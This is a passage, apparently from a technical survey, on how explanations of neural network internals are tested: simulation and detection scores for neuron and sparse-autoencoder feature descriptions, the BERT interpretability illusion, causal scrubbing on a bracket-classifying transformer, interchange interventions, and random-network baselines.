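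The test also reveals little about weak activations, because the strong excerpts exclude them and five random excerpts may not contain any. A score of 0.8 therefore predicts that GPT-4 can use the description to tell the neuron's strongest examples from random text, but not that the correlation would be 0.8 on a new sample of ordinary text.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Even the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading, because they depend on the dataset that the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

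The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels included people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A description based on any one of these datasets would have seemed plausible but would have failed on the other two.

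Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they chose each set. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. The annotators also saw patterns in 27 of 33 sets chosen the same way for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples was therefore no sign that the network used that neuron to represent anything in particular.

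Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset's vectors occupy their own region. Within a dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from a cluster of similar sentences, and that cluster differs between datasets. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that other annotators didn't.

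Some neurons did have consistent relationships with particular words. For 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common within a single dataset as the activation increased. This held in all four datasets for about 2 per cent of the pairs, which would almost never happen by chance, since the chance rate for one dataset is 1.7 per cent. Looking at ten top sentences is a poor way to find these relationships, because the sentences usually have other things in common too.

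### Two kinds of error

A description can be wrong because the unit is inactive in cases the description covers, or active in cases it doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues measure the first problem with precision, the share of covered cases in which the unit is active, and the second with recall, the share of the unit's activations that the description covers. On the held-out news articles, the description "years" had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.41.

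A test can only find an error if its texts include one, so each kind needs its own sample.

| Texts in the test | What they measure | Error they reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts that fit the description | Precision | The unit is silent where it should be active |
| Texts on which the unit is active | Recall | The unit is active where it should be silent |
| Random texts | Both, given enough text | Few errors of either kind if the unit and the concept are rare |

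Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", an error that simulation scores can easily miss. The strong excerpts contain "2000", so any text with "2001" would probably have to be among the five random excerpts. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that the test includes one is only about 0.5 per cent. The description would usually get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

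The researchers measured both kinds of error on 300 of the neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. For recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. For instance, the neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

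Within this high-scoring group, descriptions with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate. The correlation between the simulation score and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weaker within such a narrow range, so the simulation score may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones.

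The descriptions did even worse at identifying neurons that affect behaviour. In one task, GPT-2 XL had to continue "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". Huang and colleagues chose neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, such as verbs, and replaced their activations with those from another input. On most tasks this changed the answer about as often as doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had much larger effects, so the network did contain neurons that mattered, but selecting by description mostly missed them. No single neuron was enough to change the answer on any task. These results rule out using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, though they don't refute a description meant only to specify when a neuron is active.

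Letting a description have several parts can improve recall. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to sort a neuron's activations into separate meanings and describe each one. The agents revise the descriptions based on how well the descriptions match the activations, and the results correlate better with the real activations than descriptions written in one pass. The final description still needs to be tested on text the agents haven't seen.

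### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, and simulating every feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scores that need less compute, two of which have become common. In detection, a language model is given a description and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. For a feature that responds to years, the description "history articles" might do well on detection because history articles often contain years, but fuzzing would test whether the description identifies the right tokens.

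Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, uses a version of fuzzing that draws its positive examples from across the range of activation strengths, which corrects some of the bias towards the strongest examples. The negative examples are passages that don't activate the feature, with random tokens highlighted, and they may be too easy for the judge. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a randomly highlighted token will almost never be "stop", so the judge will rarely make a mistake. The error would become obvious only in passages where "stop" follows some other word. The group notes that simulation scores also favour broad descriptions. Bills and colleagues had noticed that their own descriptions tended to be too broad.

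Detection scores also need converting before they say anything about ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in a share $b$ of ordinary passages. The judge flags a share $s$ of the active passages and a share $f$ of the inactive ones. The share of flagged passages that really activate the feature is then

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

A judge that correctly classifies 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of inactive ones will score 95 per cent on a balanced test. But if the feature is active in only 1 per cent of ordinary passages, just 16 per cent of the passages the judge flags will activate it. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 50 active and 50 inactive passages, its false-positive rate $f$ could still be nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, in which case about 85 per cent of its flags on ordinary text would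 be wrong. Researchers who want to use a description to find a rare feature therefore need to test it on many more inactive passages than active ones, preferably including some inactive passages that nearly fit the description.

For another score in the same paper, a judge considers what happens when a feature is changed, rather than which text activates it. This method gave good explanations of some features that the other methods had missed.

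### Features that miss their own concept

A description may fail because the feature itself responds inconsistently to similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without a description. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it for ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In effect, this is the precision of an ideal description, one that covers all text like the examples and nothing else.

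Tian and colleagues applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested scored well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15 per cent of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23.

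Some generated passages could also have failed to activate their features because they were poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare the passages with the originals. People rated 79 per cent of the 62 failed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, and 83 per cent of the passages that did activate the features. The language model was evidently writing the right kind of text, but the features did not always activate on it.

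One known cause is that autoencoders learn to use few features at a time. If a feature for algebra is active, a more general feature for mathematics may stay inactive. The label "mathematics" would then fit every passage that activates the general feature, but a reader relying on it would wrongly expect the feature to activate on algebra. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider, across seven types of autoencoder. The extent of the problem in the largest ones is hard to judge, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were very rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. At a width of one million, they excluded 79 per cent of the features.

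### Models that write descriptions and examples

Another way to test a description is to write new text that fits it and see whether the unit responds. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version called Summarize and Score, which compares a unit's average activation on such text with its average on unrelated text. Its developers tried it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and it found the correct description for 88 per cent of the units. When they added a lot of noise or restricted the text available for finding descriptions, it still found about 67 per cent. Few other methods have been tested this way, because nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron.

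Other researchers have trained language models to read activations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation vector into text and another reconstructs the vector from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

Accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation, but the words may not mean what a reader would think. If the first model wrote "Tuesday" for every activation about contract law, and the second learned to decode it, the reconstruction could be accurate even though the description would mislead other readers. The models may also add information from what they learned in training. To find out whether the words are informative, researchers need to have a person or a different model make predictions from them.

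De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model that writes examples instead of descriptions. It starts as a copy of the network under study, Qwen3.6-27B. Given a direction $v$ in the network's activations, such as the direction that a feature responds to, it writes a text $x$. The reward is

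$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the network's activation vector at token $t$. The reward is highest when the text produces an activation that points exactly along $v$. Anyone can check an example by running the network on it once, without having to trust a judge or a second trained model.

The researchers tested the model on 512 autoencoder features that it hadn't seen in training. With eight attempts, its examples activated 89 per cent of them. For about 30 per cent, its best example produced a stronger activation than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Even with 64 attempts, none of its examples activated 6.5 per cent of the features. Rare features were harder to activate, as were features that depend on a token's position in a list or table.

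The check shows that a particular text activates the feature, but not what the feature responds to in general. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions from the generated examples and tested them by detection on held-out text. These descriptions covered 38 per cent of the passages that activated the features, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions written from ordinary text, but they were better at rejecting passages that didn't. The training rewards the single best example, so the examples for a feature tend to resemble one another and the descriptions are too narrow. Using natural-language autoencoders to generate the examples gave descriptions of about the same quality.

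Natural-language autoencoders did better at identifying what the network was representing on a single input. In one test, each prompt referred indirectly to something it didn't name, such as a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". The autoencoder's text named it for 82 per cent of the prompts, compared with 50 per cent for the generated examples and 32 per cent for similar passages from ordinary text. This is evidence that the text is informative, although a capable model could sometimes have worked out "bear" from a description of the prompt, whether or not the network had.

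### Whether most neurons have one main job

Low scores for neurons were one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Some have since returned to neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons give as sparse a description of a network as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Cammarata, who worked on the original simulation scores and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and another with negative values counts as two poles with one job each. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

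These figures come from preliminary audits, and they depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the answer changes with how weak activations are treated. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as separate jobs. The essay argues that these extra jobs mostly grow out of the main one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. This history may explain why the neuron responds to all three, but a description still has to mention "do it yourself" to predict the neuron's response to that phrase.

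Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions more directly in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts it was using, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They therefore concentrated on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of each neuron's range. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which did well in three tests:

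- A judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.
- Text written from a description could activate a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The simulation result is the strongest evidence of the three, because the predictions had to be accurate enough to preserve the network's behaviour. The 95 per cent figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is unlikely to expose a description that is too broad. These results are compatible with the poor ones from Huang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 XL, a much older network, and counted every activation above zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons only when they were strongly active.

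Whether it is safe to ignore weaker activations depends on the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent in the original test. Although the share fell with size, the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In such networks, descriptions of only the strongest activations could leave out much of what matters.

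That month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, made a related claim based on what neurons do to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the writer of the Gospel of John. These topics seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect in both cases is to add "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

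This result supports a description of what a neuron does to the network, whereas simulation and detection test descriptions of what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it can have a consistent effect even if it responds to a wide variety of inputs. Knowing that it adds "John" doesn't tell a researcher which mentions of John will activate it. The result also depends on the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a network represents at its intermediate layers. They report that noise can corrupt its readings, and have developed an improved version. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, so they didn't rely on the readings alone.

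*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons chosen by their apparent meaning work on a practical task. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text based on what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering the network's behaviour.

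## Testing circuits and algorithms by swapping activations

A network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose two neurons both record whether a sentence is a question, but only the first connects to anything that affects the output. A probe can read this information from either neuron, and the description "active on questions" will pass any test on held-out text for both. To tell the neurons apart, researchers have to change their activations. Replacing a neuron's activation on a question with its activation on a statement may change the output for the first neuron, but never for the second.

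Hayne and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, looked for this problem in four image-recognition networks. They disabled groups of neurons and found only a weak relationship between the neurons probes had picked out and those the networks needed. They could predict the damage better by combining a neuron's selectivity with its average activity.

An explanation of how a network produces a behaviour has to predict the effects of interventions, such as swapping one activation for another. If the explanation treats the two activations as equivalent, the swap should not change the output. For swaps that should change the output, the explanation should predict the new one.

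### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a standard procedure to replace the checks that researchers improvised for each new explanation. Their test, described in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), makes the swaps that should not change the network's behaviour if the explanation is correct.

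The test needs a behaviour to explain, which is usually the network's low average loss on some dataset. It also needs the explanation in three parts:

- $G$ is a graph of the network's own computations.
- $I$ is a simpler graph of the computation that, according to the explanation, the network performs.
- $c$ matches each step in $I$ to a part of $G$. Any part of $G$ without a match is supposed to be irrelevant.

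In the researchers' example, each input has three numbers and a true-or-false label that the network has to predict. Parts A, B and C of the network feed into a final part. According to the explanation, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is, and the final part outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under this explanation, the third number and part C don't matter.

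This explanation determines which activations are interchangeable. A should reach the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researchers can therefore swap A's activations between these inputs. They can't swap B's activations, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. They can swap the final part's activations, because at least one check succeeds on each input. They can replace C's activation with its value on any input.

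Causal scrubbing makes all these kinds of swap in the same run. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 1, 9) with the label "true".
2. For the final part, draw an input that should give the same answer as the reference, such as (2, 7, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 7, 4) on the first check, such as (1, 8, 6). For B, draw one that agrees with it on the second check, such as (6, 9, 2).
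4. Run A with 1 as its first number and B with 9 as its second. Take the numbers that A and B should ignore from random inputs, and run C on a random input too.
5. Compute the network's output from these activations, and its loss on the reference label.
6. Repeat many times and average the losses.

None of the numbers in the reference input reach the network. But if the explanation is right, B's check succeeds and the network still outputs "true".

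### From an explanation to a distribution over activations

The algorithm turns an explanation into something researchers can simulate from. Each run draws a set of activations from a distribution that depends on the explanation. Write $f(x)$ for the network's loss on input $x$, and $f_T(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for its loss when each of the $n$ paths from input to output gets its own copy of the input. The test compares

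$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_1,\dots,x_n)\sim \tilde{\mathcal D}_h}\big[f_T(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D}\big[f(x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the ordinary distribution of inputs and $\tilde{\mathcal D}_h$ is the distribution that explanation $h$ implies. Chan and colleagues prove that $\tilde{\mathcal D}_h$ is the most random distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that satisfies one constraint. The inputs to each step of the explanation must have the same joint distribution as they do in ordinary data.

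In the example, the two checks succeed together as often as they do in the real data. But once the results of the checks are fixed, A's activation is independent of B's. The explanation therefore implies a strong claim about correlations that its diagram doesn't show. If A and B also share information about the third number, and the network uses that information, the scrubbed network should do worse.

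Researchers must also choose whether to take the irrelevant parts' activations from one random input or several. Chan and colleagues treat these as slightly different hypotheses. By default, they use one random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed into the same step, and a separate one for each step.

The simulations would allow many comparisons, but Chan and colleagues compare only the average loss. They decided against comparing the full distribution of losses because an explanation would then have to account for any noise in the network's behaviour.

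### A network that checks brackets

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. Its accuracy on randomly generated strings was 99.99 per cent and its loss was 0.0003.

One way to solve the task is to read the string from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. The researchers thought the network did something similar with proportions. In their explanation, a head in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. Two later heads, which I'll call the count heads, check that the whole string has equal numbers of each bracket. Another, the depth head, checks that the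 total never falls below zero.

The researchers first tested a version in which the count heads only compare the numbers of brackets. They then added a check that the first bracket is an opening one, and later specified how the heads get their information.

| Explanation | Loss | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count heads compare numbers, depth head checks depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
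| Adds how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Adds how the depth head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% |

The last column puts the loss on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

The network's ordinary loss of 0.0003 counts as 100 per cent, and the loss of 4.30 after the researchers randomly shuffled which label went with which output counts as 0 per cent. For the last explanation, the formula gives (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 72 per cent.

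The score fell as the claims became more specific because specific claims allow more swaps. A single run testing the last explanation can combine activations from 51 different strings. All five explanations would fail a strict predictive check because the standard errors were small. Even the best had a loss of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03, about ten standard errors above the network's own loss. The percentages are meant to show how serious the mismatch is.

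### Checking the explanation's own answer

Causal scrubbing compares the network's behavior before and after the swaps, without checking what output the explanation predicts. Suppose someone gets the final step of the three-number example backwards and claims that the network outputs "true" when neither check succeeds. Two inputs that agree on whether either check succeeds also agree on whether neither does, so this explanation permits the same swaps as the correct one and gets the same score.

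Interchange interventions can catch this mistake. Researchers run the network on a base input, but replace one activation with the value it takes on a source input. They make the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm and compare the two outputs. With (5, 1, 9) as the base and (2, 0, 8) as the source, replacing A's activation should make the first check fail. The second check already fails, so the algorithm predicts that the output will change from "true" to "false".

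The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If $M$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and activation $a$ corresponds to variable $v$, then for $N$ pairs of base inputs $b_i$ and source inputs $s_i$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[M\big(b_i;\,\mathrm{do}(a=a(s_i))\big) = H\big(b_i;\,\mathrm{do}(v=v(s_i))\big)\Big].$$

A high score is weak evidence for an explanation if the explanation predicts that few swaps will change the output. Suppose the first and second numbers are each greater than 3 on 90 per cent of inputs, independently. If the network gets the right answer without using A, its output will match the explanation's prediction on 98.2 per cent of random swaps of A. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing pairs of inputs for which the algorithm predicts a change.

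Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the theory behind these tests to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2021 and 2022. Geiger's group applied the theory to networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, including sentences with negation and quantifiers such as "every". The lab points out that researchers have to guess which activation corresponds to which variable. If they test the wrong pairings, they may miss an algorithm that the network uses.

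*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to variables that are spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is $p+q$ and another's is $p-q$, and researchers want to swap only $p$. On the base input, $p=1$ and $q=2$, so the activations are 3 and −1. On the source input, $p=5$ and $q=7$, so they are 12 and −2. Swapping the first neuron's activation gives 12 and −1, which corresponds to $p=5.5$ and $q=6.5$, so both variables change. To change only $p$, the researchers can convert the activations to $p$ and $q$, swap $p$, and convert back, which gives 7 and 3.

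Geiger and colleagues also describe causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in the same mathematical language. Their theory is deterministic, so researchers who want a predictive version of it must still choose a distribution over swaps.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* shows that causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and a third method each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. In the comments on Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the forum post that introduced the method, a reader asked whether it could also include swaps that should change the network's behaviour. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could put the network in states it never normally enters, so a correct explanation of its normal operation might fail the test.

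### Explanations that pass when they are wrong

An explanation passes causal scrubbing most easily when it claims very little. Chan and colleagues' baseline, which treats the whole bracket network as a single step that outputs the answer, recovers 100 per cent of the performance because it permits no swaps inside the network. A score is therefore informative only when reported with the swaps that the explanation allowed.

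An explanation can also pass because it names a feature correlated with the right one. In the translation example, where the doctors and the men are the same people, "detects doctors" and "detects men" permit the same swaps and get the same score. The bracket experiments had a milder version of this problem. The string ")(()" has equal numbers of each bracket but starts with a closing one, and the count heads treated such strings as unbalanced. The explanation that ignored the first bracket still scored 88 per cent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they would not have learned from this score alone that anything was missing.

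Sometimes the data contain no suitable inputs to swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a claim about texts with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular last name at three others. The web probably contains only one such text, so researchers have nothing to swap it with unless they can write new examples.

An explanation can also seem complete when it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, because their effect can cancel that of helpful parts it also leaves out. In the indirect-object task, some heads lower the score of the correct name. Suppose the heads in an explanation add 3 to that score, some helpful heads that the researchers missed add 1, and some inhibitory heads that they also missed subtract 1, for a total of 3. If the researchers replace the activations of all the heads they left out, and these replacements add nothing on average, the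 total is still 3.

Swaps can also remove correlations that hurt the network. Suppose the network adds two terms, $X$ and $Y$, that interfere with its answer. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of their sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.5) = 3.$$

If the explanation lets researchers draw the two terms from different inputs, the correlation disappears and the variance falls to 2. When the loss is proportional to this variance, the scrubbed network's loss is a third lower than the real network's, so the explanation gets a better score because it wrongly treats the terms as independent.

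Something like this happened in the bracket experiments. The depth head's input at each position is a sum of several terms. An early explanation of the head scored 77 per cent when the researchers drew all the terms at each position from one string, 81 per cent when they drew them from two, and 84 per cent when they drew them from four. Splitting the terms made the explanation more specific, so the test should have become harder to pass. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because some strings carried a misleading sign of imbalance and mixing terms from different strings diluted it.

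They suggest letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps. An explanation that allows terms to come from different inputs also allows them to come from the same input, so the adversary could choose the same input for all of them and bring the score back to 77 per cent.

Averaging the loss can hide errors too. If a network has a loss of 0.2 on one input and 0.8 on another, and the swaps reverse these figures, the average stays at 0.5 even though the network's behaviour on both inputs has changed. In a comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors notes that this cancellation explains the main examples in which the method failed to reject a false hypothesis. Using the worst result instead of the average would avoid this, but might reveal less about how wrong the explanation is overall.

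### Explanations that fail when they are right

Suppose a network reads two thermometers that normally agree. It warns of ice when both are below zero, unless the readings differ by more than ten degrees, in which case it reports a fault. "It warns of ice when both readings are below zero" correctly explains how the network behaves on ordinary data. But causal scrubbing could combine a reading of −1 from one day with a reading of −20 from another, which would trigger the fault report. The explanation would then fail the test because of a combination of readings that never occurs in its scope. Researchers could prevent this by taking both readings from the same day, but they would have to know that the difference between the readings matters.

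Chan and colleagues had to take similar precautions with the brackets. When they drew the depth head's input at each position from a different string, they required every string to be long enough to reach that position. Otherwise the head might have received several end-of-string markers at once.

The depth head also shows how swaps can magnify small errors. It detects a failure at any position, so one misleading activation can change the answer. If each of 40 separately drawn activations had a 3 per cent chance of falsely indicating imbalance, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one did. In the early test that scored 77 per cent, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61 because the scrubbed network was strongly biased towards classifying strings as unbalanced. The explanation contained an error, but drawing so many activations separately made it much more damaging.

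Exact matching works poorly for continuous quantities. If a part of the network represents temperature, its activations at 20.0 and 20.1 degrees should be nearly interchangeable, but causal scrubbing doesn't allow them to be swapped. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, because the method requires exact matches while its developers accept explanations that recover less than 100 per cent of the performance. They experimented with a version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but had not decided how it should combine two hypotheses.

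As with circuits, researchers have to choose what replaces the parts that are irrelevant according to an explanation. Chan and colleagues prefer using activations from random inputs over zeros or means. They argue that "irrelevant" usually means that a part's activation carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work without that part. An activation from a random input keeps the part's usual range of values but removes the connection to the current input.

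Replacing the activation of part of a network with zero or its mean can make that part look more or less important than it is. For example, setting a part to its mean might raise the network's numerical estimates. The change would then look harmful on inputs where the estimates were already too high and helpful where they were too low, even if the part carries no relevant information.

In another of their examples, engineers trained a network while randomly switching parts off, so that it learned to work without them. The network normally uses parts $M_1$ and $M_2$, but falls back on $M_3$ when $M_2$ is off. Setting $M_2$ to zero activates this backup, so the output barely changes and $M_2$ looks irrelevant. Replacing $M_2$'s activation with one from another input leaves the backup off and shows that the network was relying on $M_2$.

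Random replacements also have a drawback, because they can add false information as well as remove true information. Suppose two heads each output the correct name in a sentence. Setting one head's activation to its mean leaves the other's output intact, but replacing it with an activation from another sentence introduces a second name, which may compete with the first. This competition may partly explain the indirect-object circuit's lower faithfulness scores under swapping.

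### What the percentages mean

Chan and colleagues caution that the percentage score isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and that it can be negative or exceed 100. A score of 72 per cent therefore doesn't show that the explanation covers almost three quarters of what the bracket network does.

The scores depend heavily on the zero point. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so giving every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would produce a loss of 0.57. On the published scale, this guess would recover 87 per cent of the performance, more than the most specific explanation did. If the guess were the zero point, the best explanation would score 48 per cent instead of 93, and the most specific one −113 per cent instead of 72.

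The researchers chose shuffled labels because they wanted to explain the network's guesses, and shuffling leaves those guesses unchanged. The network is usually very confident, so its loss is high when it is wrong. For example, the loss is 6.9 when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.001. The most specific explanation does better when measured by accuracy. The scrubbed network was right on 82 per cent of strings, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". The swaps had left some useful information in place, but the network's predictions from it were far too confident.

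Small differences in the score can also matter. The explanation in which the first-layer head supplies information to the count heads scored 88 per cent. When the researchers replaced that head's contribution with its output on a random string, the score fell only to 84 per cent. A reader who saw only the lower score might not realise that the explanation was missing one of its main steps.

Some months after the post appeared, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these scores. They cited "numbers like 20% and 50%" for the bracket and induction experiments, which are lower than the final scores in the post, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95 per cent was basically correct. They thought explanations with scores this low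 might be good enough for work on AI safety, or so incomplete as to be useless.

Buck Shlegeris, another name on the paper's list of authors,

 who may have written that comment too, was more pessimistic in a later review. Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, because it tests the whole explanation at once. But the review credits the work mainly with negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and preferred to judge methods by their practical use.

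The review also suggests that few researchers adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement and gives explanations poor scores, which Shlegeris thinks they deserve. Another commenter agreed that the poor scores had put people off, but pointed to successes on very small networks. The commenter had used causal scrubbing to test the explanation of the modular addition network and found that the explanation held up quite well. Shlegeris accepted that the method had been useful in some cases.

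A reader, Thomas Kwa, asked whether this pessimism also applied to circuits that identify the important parts of a network without explaining what each one does. A respondent took no firm position but suggested that the answer would depend on the network's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be.

Other intervention scores can be just as hard to interpret. In activation patching, researchers run a network on a corrupted prompt, replace one part's activation with its value from the original prompt, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such tests, warns that the score depends on the prompts and doesn't show that only the chosen parts could perform the task. A low score can also mislead, because if the network needs two parts together, restoring either one alone recovers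 nothing.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests and applies them to published circuits. For two of these circuits, removing 20 per cent of their connections had little effect on how well they approximated the network.

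## Comparing an explanation with random and rival ones

To interpret a score, researchers need to know what the same method would produce if the explanation were false. Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right only half the time, but a probe on a copy of the model with random weights might also reach 70 per cent. In that case, the score is no evidence that the model learned anything about sentiment.

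### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result in BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence. These averages correlated with sentiment along several of the directions in which they varied most, and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives different words different activations, so the probe can learn which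 words tend to appear in negative reviews. The activations do predict sentiment, so testing the probe on held-out sentences can't reveal that the network never learned to compute it.

The researchers propose a test that repeats the whole analysis on randomized networks:

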